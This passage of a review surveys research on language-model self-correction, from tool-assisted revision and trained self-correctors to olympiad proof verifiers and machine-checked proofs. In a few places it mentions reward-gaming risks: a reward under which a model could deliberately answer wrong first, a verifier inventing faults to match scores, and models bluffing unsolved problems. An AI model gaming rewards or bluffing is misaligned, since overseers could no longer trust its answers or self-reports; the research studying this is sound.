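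A later experiment gives more reason to doubt that models are good judges of their own safety. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared revision with and without outside tools. In one test, models wrote 25 continuations for each of 1,000 harmless openings that can lead to offensive text. The test measured the share of openings for which Perspective, an online service that rates text, rated at least one continuation as probably toxic. ChatGPT's share fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent when it revised using Perspective's ratings, but rose to 22.3 percent when it used its own. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

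The fall to 4.0 percent probably exaggerates the benefit, because Perspective supplied both the feedback and the final scores. A model that learned to avoid whatever Perspective rates as toxic would score well even where those ratings are wrong. The rise without the tool is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT may have assessed toxicity differently from Perspective, but if so, its own judgement was a poor guide to this measure of safety.

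### Search results and separate checkers

Gou and colleagues ran a similar comparison using 500 factual questions from each of three collections. The model first reasoned to an answer from memory. Then, for up to three rounds, it wrote search queries, read a short extract from the top result for each, criticised its answer and corrected it. In the version without tools, the model followed the same prompts but wrote the "evidence" itself.

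The scores are F1, here the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference answer, averaged over the three collections:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Vote over 10 answers from memory | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Revision without search | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Search while answering, no revision | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Search while answering, then revision with search | 65.3 | 68.0 |
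| Answer from memory, then revision with search | 65.3 | 69.8 |

Revision without search did not improve GPT-3.5's answers and helped ChatGPT about as much as voting did. Revision with search added 5.6 and 7.7 points. The fifth row is the fairest test of revision itself, because the first answers had already used the search engine. Revision still added 5.1 and 6.4 points there.

A possible reason is that a draft makes it easier to know what to search for. Kamoi and colleagues list this among the conditions that favour revision with outside information. Someone who suspects the answer is a particular film can look it up, whereas the original question may not contain a useful search term.

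Search did not solve the problem of when to revise. When Gou and colleagues used oracle labels to revise only wrong answers, ChatGPT's average rose to 74.5, which was 4.6 points higher than with ordinary revision with search. Part of that difference must come from right answers that the model would otherwise have changed to wrong ones.

The outside signal can also be another model. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested a model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, which were supplied. The model reasoned in small written steps, each making a single link, such as from a film to its director. After each step, either the same model or a separate checker compared the step with the passages and asked for a correction if it found a fault.

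Across five open models and 3,000 questions, accuracy was 76.7 percent without checks, 75.2 percent when the models checked themselves and 85.6 percent with the separate checker. Self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Splitting an answer into checkable steps was therefore not enough to make self-checking help here, unlike in Chain-of-Verification. One difference is that Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft from the model during its checks, whereas these models judged each step as part of their own reasoning.

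The checker had the same passages as the models it corrected, and at 8 billion parameters it was smaller than two of them. Its advantage came from training on about 11,500 examples of sound and faulty steps. Kwon and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models on 300 questions each. GPT-5.4 mini scored 86.7 percent without checks, 84.3 when it checked itself and 90.0 with the separate checker. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's three scores ranked the same way. With so few questions, differences of two or three points could be chance, though the larger test found differences in the same direction.

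### Running the code

Running a program shows whether it crashes and what it outputs. If somebody has written tests, running them also shows whether the output is right.

Gou and colleagues tested the weaker kind of signal. Models solved maths problems by writing short Python programs, and for each revision they received the program's error message or the number it computed, but no tests or answer key. In the table below, SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic problems, and TabMWP is a set of maths problems about tabular data.

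| Model and task | First program | Revised without running it | Revised after running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, but their evidence is weaker for these programs than for factual questions, because 70 to 80 percent of the average gain remained without it. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from TabMWP, where revision without feedback added 12 and 20 points. Gains that large may mean that the first prompt was poorly suited to the task. Running the code made revision more reliable on GSM8K but did not prevent GPT-3.5's loss on SVAMP.

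The limited benefit makes sense because the signal contains little information. If a program that should compute the cost of 12 pizzas returns 96, the number alone doesn't show whether the model misread the price. It would raise suspicion only if it were absurd, such as a negative cost. An error message is more useful, but many wrong programs run without producing one.

Revision works better when a model can test its code. Huang and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, describe a computer running unit tests as a "perfect verifier" when the problem fully specifies what the code should do. They cite earlier work on "self-debugging", in which models substantially improved their code after seeing the results of running it. A model can also leave a program alone once it passes the tests, as it could if an oracle label marked the program correct. Even so, Olausson and colleagues found that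 repairing programs brought only modest gains over generating new ones with the same amount of compute.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Most of these experiments simultaneously change what the model knows about its errors and whether it gets outside help. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a test that separates finding a fault from fixing it. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including mathematics (32 percent), the humanities and social sciences (19 percent) and law (14 percent). The sources include essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam.

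Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes/no items. Some checklists came from the original institutions. For most of the others, language models drafted the list from a reference answer and the researchers reviewed it by hand. Specialists with doctorates approved 96 percent of the items in a sample. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the list, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

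A model has up to five turns, of which the first is its initial answer. In self-refinement, it decides at each turn whether to improve its answer or stop, without any feedback. In guided refinement, it learns which checklist items its last answer failed. These are the pass rates for some of the 34 models:

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
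| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The study included some of the strongest models of 2025, but none of its 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from self-refinement. Guided refinement added 50 to 85 points for all but the small models.

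The strict pass mark probably hides little progress by the best models, although an answer that improves from meeting six of ten items to meeting nine still fails. If the items were independent, a pass rate of 29.5 percent would correspond to meeting about 88.4 percent of them, and 31.3 percent to about 88.9. Even a small general improvement would have raised the pass rate by more than 1.8 points.

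Results varied somewhat by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 without any feedback, but both barely improved in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Revision may have helped in law because a legal essay can gain marks by covering one more issue, and adding an issue seldom makes the rest of the essay wrong. Claude's 7.8-point gain is only about 11 problems out of 140.

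Lee and colleagues then gave two models the complete checklist during revision, without telling them which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent after five turns, compared with 31.3 percent with no checklist and 94.7 percent with the failed items marked. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2 percent, compared with 4.6 percent with no checklist and 69.7 percent with the failed items marked. For both models, most of the improvement came from the list of what the answer should contain, and marking the failed items added another 19 to 22 points.

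This suggests that "finding the fault" covers two different problems. A model may know the standard but not notice that its draft falls short, as when ChatGPT approved its own wrong solutions to maths problems, or it may not know the standard. A student who rereads a bar exam essay without the marking scheme has the second problem, and reading more carefully solves only part of it. RefineBench's low self-refinement scores therefore measure more than how badly models detect errors.

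The guided scores may also make fixing answers look easier than it is. The feedback consists of the same items that decide the grade, so it works much like an oracle label for each part of the answer. Many items come from a reference answer, so some may give away part of the solution. For example, a model told to mention a certain legal rule in its essay no longer has to work out that the rule applies. The results show that large models can carry out specific instructions for improvement, but not that they could have solved the problem if told only that something was wrong.

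Another experiment supports the view that these models find it harder to detect errors than to fix them. Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of each checklist, chosen in advance. The models corrected nearly everything they received feedback on but made little progress on the rest, although they were rewriting the same answer. When DeepSeek-R1 revisited its answers, it wrote 70 percent less reasoning per turn than it had for its first answer. In one example from its third turn, it mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent and decided that no changes were necessary.

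## Models trained to check their own work

Madaan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to criticise its own answers without training it to do so, which might explain why it failed to improve in mathematics. Training can teach a model this skill by using an answer key to reward good revisions. The finished model revises without the key, so this is still intrinsic self-correction.

### Why copying good corrections fails

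The simplest approach is fine-tuning, in which researchers collect examples of successful corrections and train the model to produce similar text. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. The model answered a problem, received an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The last two columns give shares of all 500 problems in the MATH500 test.

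| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
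| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training on successful corrections alone made the damage slightly worse. Every example began with a wrong answer, so the model never learned when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right removed most of the damage, but the model also corrected fewer errors, and in the fifth row it corrected none. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this pattern, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

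The other problem is that the examples contain the untrained model's mistakes, and a model makes different mistakes after training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch, because the model practises on answers it has just written and receives a reward when they are right. But it doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can get the full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, models moved towards the second strategy.

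SCoRe discourages that strategy in two stages. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving out some smaller penalties, the model learns to maximise:

```
Stage I:   r2 − β · (distance of its first answers from the untrained model's)
Stage II:  r1 + r2 + α · (r2 − r1)
```

In Stage I, the penalty β keeps the first answers roughly unchanged, so the model can raise its reward only by improving the second. Stage II trains both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. With α at 2, for example, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

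With those numbers, a model would get the most reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose, but the results show no sign of that. First-answer accuracy was 60.0 percent with and without the bonus, while the bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 percent.

### What SCoRe gained

Kumar and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers, and revising raised its MATH score by 4.4 points. It corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, a split that would rarely occur by chance. The 15.6-point gain they report is the difference between this change and that of the untrained model, which lost 11.2 points when it revised.

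Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model spoiled 30 percent of its right answers and the trained one about 2 percent, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only from about 10 to 14.5 percent. In one correction, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1, then replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

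The gain was larger in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, scored 52.4 percent on its first attempt and 64.6 percent on its second. When Kumar and colleagues ran Self-Refine on the same models without this training, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on MATH and 1.2 points on HumanEval.

On MATH, a stricter comparison is with a model trained only to give one good answer. That model scored 61.8 percent on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts. Self-correction also beat voting when Kumar and colleagues fixed the number of solutions at 32 per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and correcting each once raised it by 10.5. Prompted self-critique has rarely beaten voting with the same amount of compute. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, and later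 rounds may help less.

### Reflection inside one long answer

A reasoning model can criticize its own answer without being asked. Before the user sees a reply, it may reach an answer, write "Wait", try another method and then return to the first answer. Researchers call the passages after the first answer reflections, and many have credited them for the strong performance of reasoning models.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflections change a model's answer. They collected 3,427 answers from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another language model read each chain of reasoning and marked every line that contained a possible final answer. People checked a sample of 426 marks and judged 94 percent of them correct. A program then compared each candidate answer with the answer key, which let the researchers class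 each reflection by whether the answer before it and the answer after it were right.

More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the total length but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

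The 2 percent is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, reflects three times on each, and corrects four of its 20 errors. It has fixed a fifth of its errors, but only 1.3 percent of its reflections were corrective. Something similar may happen in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Cutting off its reasoning at the first candidate answer lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, which suggests that the later reasoning fixed, on balance, up to a fifth of the wrong first answers. The method also leaves out any error that a model corrects before its first candidate answer.

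The training experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models learn to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues cut off chains of reasoning after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two ordinary models on equal amounts of text from each cutoff. Models trained on chains with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflections for 0.3. Varying the share of training examples that showed a real correction, from none to all, made no difference.

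Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by at most 0.3 points. This resembles the collapse that Kumar and colleagues found when they rewarded right answers without a bonus for correction.

### Errors that reasoning models recover from

Models can also correct an error without showing the correction in their visible reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In one case the error led the model to conclude $20 in its reasoning, but it then gave the user the correct answer, $18. On altered grade-school problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered silently in 55 to 78 percent of cases and openly corrected the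 error in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B more often corrected itself openly.

The models also recovered on new, unpublished problems, so memory of published answers doesn't seem to explain the recovery. Phan and colleagues then compared the models' internal numbers in recovered answers with those in ordinary ones and took the average difference, which they call a critique vector. Adding this vector while a model worked made it better at detecting errors, and subtracting it made it worse. This is good evidence that critique inside the model affects its answers.

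However, the models rarely recovered from their own errors. On unaltered grade-school problems, they reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in at most 1.9 percent of cases. The model with that rate recovered from about one in nine of its wrong conclusions. As in Tsui's tests of the blind spot, inserted errors are a poor guide to how models handle natural ones.

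On harder problems, models can struggle to overcome even a planted error. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a model's reasoning. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. This change lowered accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. Both versions ended with the word "Alternatively", which gave the models a cue to try something else.

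*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were much worse at recognising a wrong solution than at solving the same question from scratch. This contradicts the assumption that checking is easier than answering, though the models had instructions not to solve the question while judging. When the wrong solution appeared in a model's own reasoning, adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, as adding "Wait" did in Tsui's study, but accuracy remained lower than when the model started from scratch.

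### Why first answers persist

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) compared models' immediate answers with those they gave separately after reasoning. After full reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer to 26 percent of the questions it had got wrong when answering immediately on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 62 percent on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A newer Qwen model with 80 billion parameters had similar rates, 32 and 59 percent.

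The two answers came from separate requests, so the model was not sticking to an earlier draft. It reached the same wrong answer both ways, perhaps because it lacked the same piece of knowledge each time. When a question has only a few options, some repeats are also coincidence. Many of the initial errors still did not recur, though in some of those cases the model gave a different wrong answer.

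A second test is closer to self-critique. Shen and Yao took cases where an answer from midway through the reasoning differed from the final one and asked Qwen3-8B to choose between them, without revealing which was which. The model chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. On MuSR, it never chose the midway answer when only that answer was right. Its accuracy on the MuSR cases with exactly one right answer was 44.1 percent, which implies that always picking the midway answer would have scored about 53 percent.

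To address this, they sent such disagreements to three other models, which solved the question without seeing either answer. This raised average accuracy across seven tests by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.1 for Qwen3-4B. But the other models provided external feedback, and at least one was far larger than the model it helped, so it is hard to tell from the gain how much independence alone helps.

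### Solving, verifying and correcting olympiad proofs

The strongest case for self-critique in mathematics comes from proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each, and a correct final answer without a sound argument earns little. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran three commercial models separately, without tools, in a loop of checking and revising solutions.

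The model first writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour and admit when a proof is incomplete. It then reviews and improves its work. Next, it is prompted separately to act as a strict olympiad grader and check the proof step by step without repairing anything. The grader sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks a proper reason. After an optional review to remove mistaken complaints, the model revises the proof and the grading starts again. A proof is accepted only after it passes five separate gradings.

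This is still self-critique, because the solver and verifier are the same model and the verifier has no answer key, search engine or program to consult. The verifier's new prompt changes what the model attends to and removes the reasoning that led to the proof, but it adds no information about whether the proof is right.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from 2025. Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7 percent, though five out of six is 83.3. The baseline scores were 31.6 percent for Gemini, 21.4 for Grok and 38.1 for GPT-5. They come from the project behind *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions and selected one for people to grade, so the baseline already included some self-assessment.

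The evidence for the loop's IMO score is the set of proofs that Huang and Yang published. In an outside test that supports the score, the MathArena project ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

Neither comparison separates the effect of criticism from that of extra computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning in one run, and the first run nearly always used them all. A proof that needs no correction takes seven runs, or up to 230,000 tokens:

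```
1 solution + 1 improvement + 5 gradings = 7 runs
```

Thirty-two solutions with the same limit could take about a million tokens, so one pass without corrections uses fewer than the baseline. But each correction adds more runs, and Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times. They acknowledge that the second step may also help by giving the model more tokens to finish its solution.

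Grading an answer repeatedly helps only if the gradings' errors are partly independent. If each grading has a 30 percent chance of missing a fault, five independent gradings will all miss it about 0.2 percent of the time. But if the model lacks the knowledge to see the fault, all five can miss it for the same reason. Huang and Yang report from experience that their verifier rarely missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

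### Training the verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check its own work, something Huang and Yang had prompted their model to do. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a dedicated verifier easily found flaws.

Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor faults and 0 for fatal ones. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's, but it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. With its judgement added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier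 itself measured that quality, so the rise partly reflects how well the verifier learned to write reports that it rates highly.

The model that writes the proofs learned from both judges:

```
reward = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s' − s|) · m
```

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s' is the model's own score for it, and m is the quality of the model's self-critique. A correct proof with an accurate, well-argued self-critique receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the self-critique properly identifies its faults, and 0 if the self-critique rates the proof as correct.

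After training, a single model wrote and checked its own proofs. Shao and colleagues let it revise its proofs up to seven times on 31 problems considered for the 2024 olympiad, and average quality rose substantially with more revisions. The verifier used to train the model also graded these proofs, so errors shared by the two could inflate the measured improvement.

Human experts graded the competition results, which came from a much larger search. The model wrote 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times, making 4,096 checks per problem before the first revision. It then revised the 64 best proofs in eight ways each, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues do not report results for the same amount of computation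 without revision.

### Aletheia

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It describes Aletheia, a research system whose generator, verifier and reviser all run on Google's Gemini Deep Think. The verifier can accept a solution, send it to the reviser for small repairs, or discard it and have the generator start again (Google DeepMind, 2026).

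Without tools, Aletheia scored 93 percent on 30 olympiad-level problems. It beat Deep Think, which ran on the same underlying model, at every amount of computation tested, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. Aletheia's computation couldn't be controlled exactly, but the result is good evidence that a loop with a separate verifier can use computation better than longer thinking alone. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising answers and how much from discarding bad attempts.

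Feng and colleagues suggest two reasons why a separate verifier helps. Training may encourage a model to bluff when it can't solve a problem, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution look well supported. Hiding that chain from the verifier would help with the second problem, much as hiding the draft helped in Chain-of-Verification.

Aletheia also often reports that it could not solve a problem. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions for fewer than 60 percent of the problems, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were right. A mathematician with limited time may prefer that to an answer for every problem. But the researchers concede, in a passage quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the system still makes more errors than human experts.

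Some errors also escape a second model. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an Aletheia proof with a fatal but well-hidden error. GPT-5.4 had difficulty disproving it because the model knew no counterexample and none was easy to find online.

### The Nemotron olympiad system

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what refinement adds. The system it describes uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs and criticism, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Official graders gave its proofs 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

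The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round, and the two specialist versions each judged every proof eight times. If no proof received full marks in all 16 judgements, the system revised the best ones using the critiques, for up to eight rounds. Three of the four proofs that earned full credit came from the first round, before any revision. The fourth, for Problem 2, came from the second round.

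Refinement mattered more on a development set of 30 problems, with a maximum score of 210. These results are for the version trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote all the proofs and judged them itself. Three other companies' models scored the final proofs:

| Search | Proofs written per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 128 | 135 |
| One round, twice as many proofs | 256 | 139 |
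| Up to eight rounds with refinement | up to 1,024 | 180 |

Doubling the number of new attempts added 4 points, while the rounds of refinement brought the score 45 points above the first row. This strongly suggests that more sampling would have needed much more compute to match the gains from revision. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Moshkov and colleagues did not test 1,024 new attempts, and the eight-round search also checked each proof more often. Adding 64 proofs from the fine-tuned version of the model raised the score from 135 to 159 and took about as much compute as doubling the first version's attempts.

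They also measured the verifier, using 300 difficult proofs and the verdicts of the same outside models:

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

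The strictest rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. In this system, a false rejection mostly delays the search, since the proof stays in the pool for revision, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. The same verifier would be nearly useless to someone who wanted a single verdict on a single proof.

Requiring unanimity did not remove errors that all three versions shared. Each version gave one accepted proof full marks eight times out of eight, though it deserved no points because it rested on a false claim about symmetry. At the olympiad, the system's proofs for Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each, but its own verifier and the outside models had rated them higher. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that model judges share.

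The competition run generated 2.31 billion tokens and took about 4,800 hours of processor time on advanced GPUs, or 800 hours per problem on average. It had produced the submitted proofs after 707 million tokens. Self-Refine used at most nine runs of a model per question, so the competition results are a poor guide to what someone can expect from asking a chatbot to check its answer once.

### Machine-checked proof

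Some mathematical systems use a similar loop, but with a proof checker as the verifier. Proofs in the languages Lean and Coq are formal enough for a program to check every step. If the program rejects a step, its error message is external feedback, like the result of running code.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria that proved 4,257 statements in Coq over about 16 days without human help. One agent wrote a proof, Coq checked it, and another agent revised it using the error message and the part still to be proved. This continued until Coq accepted the proof or the attempts ran out. A language model revised the proofs, but only Coq determined whether they were correct.

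*At the Limits of Computability* (2026), which analyses very long-running computations, uses both self-critique and rigorous verification. One model drafts informal proofs and scores their correctness as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a separate stage of rigorous verification follows. Self-critique is useful here as a low-effort filter, since a wrong score can waste work but does not affect what counts as proved.

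The proof and its formal translation can also come from different models. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof about a problem in plasma physics, and Claude translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean then checked the translated proof, which gave a guarantee that neither model could. That guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement expresses the theorem they wanted to prove.
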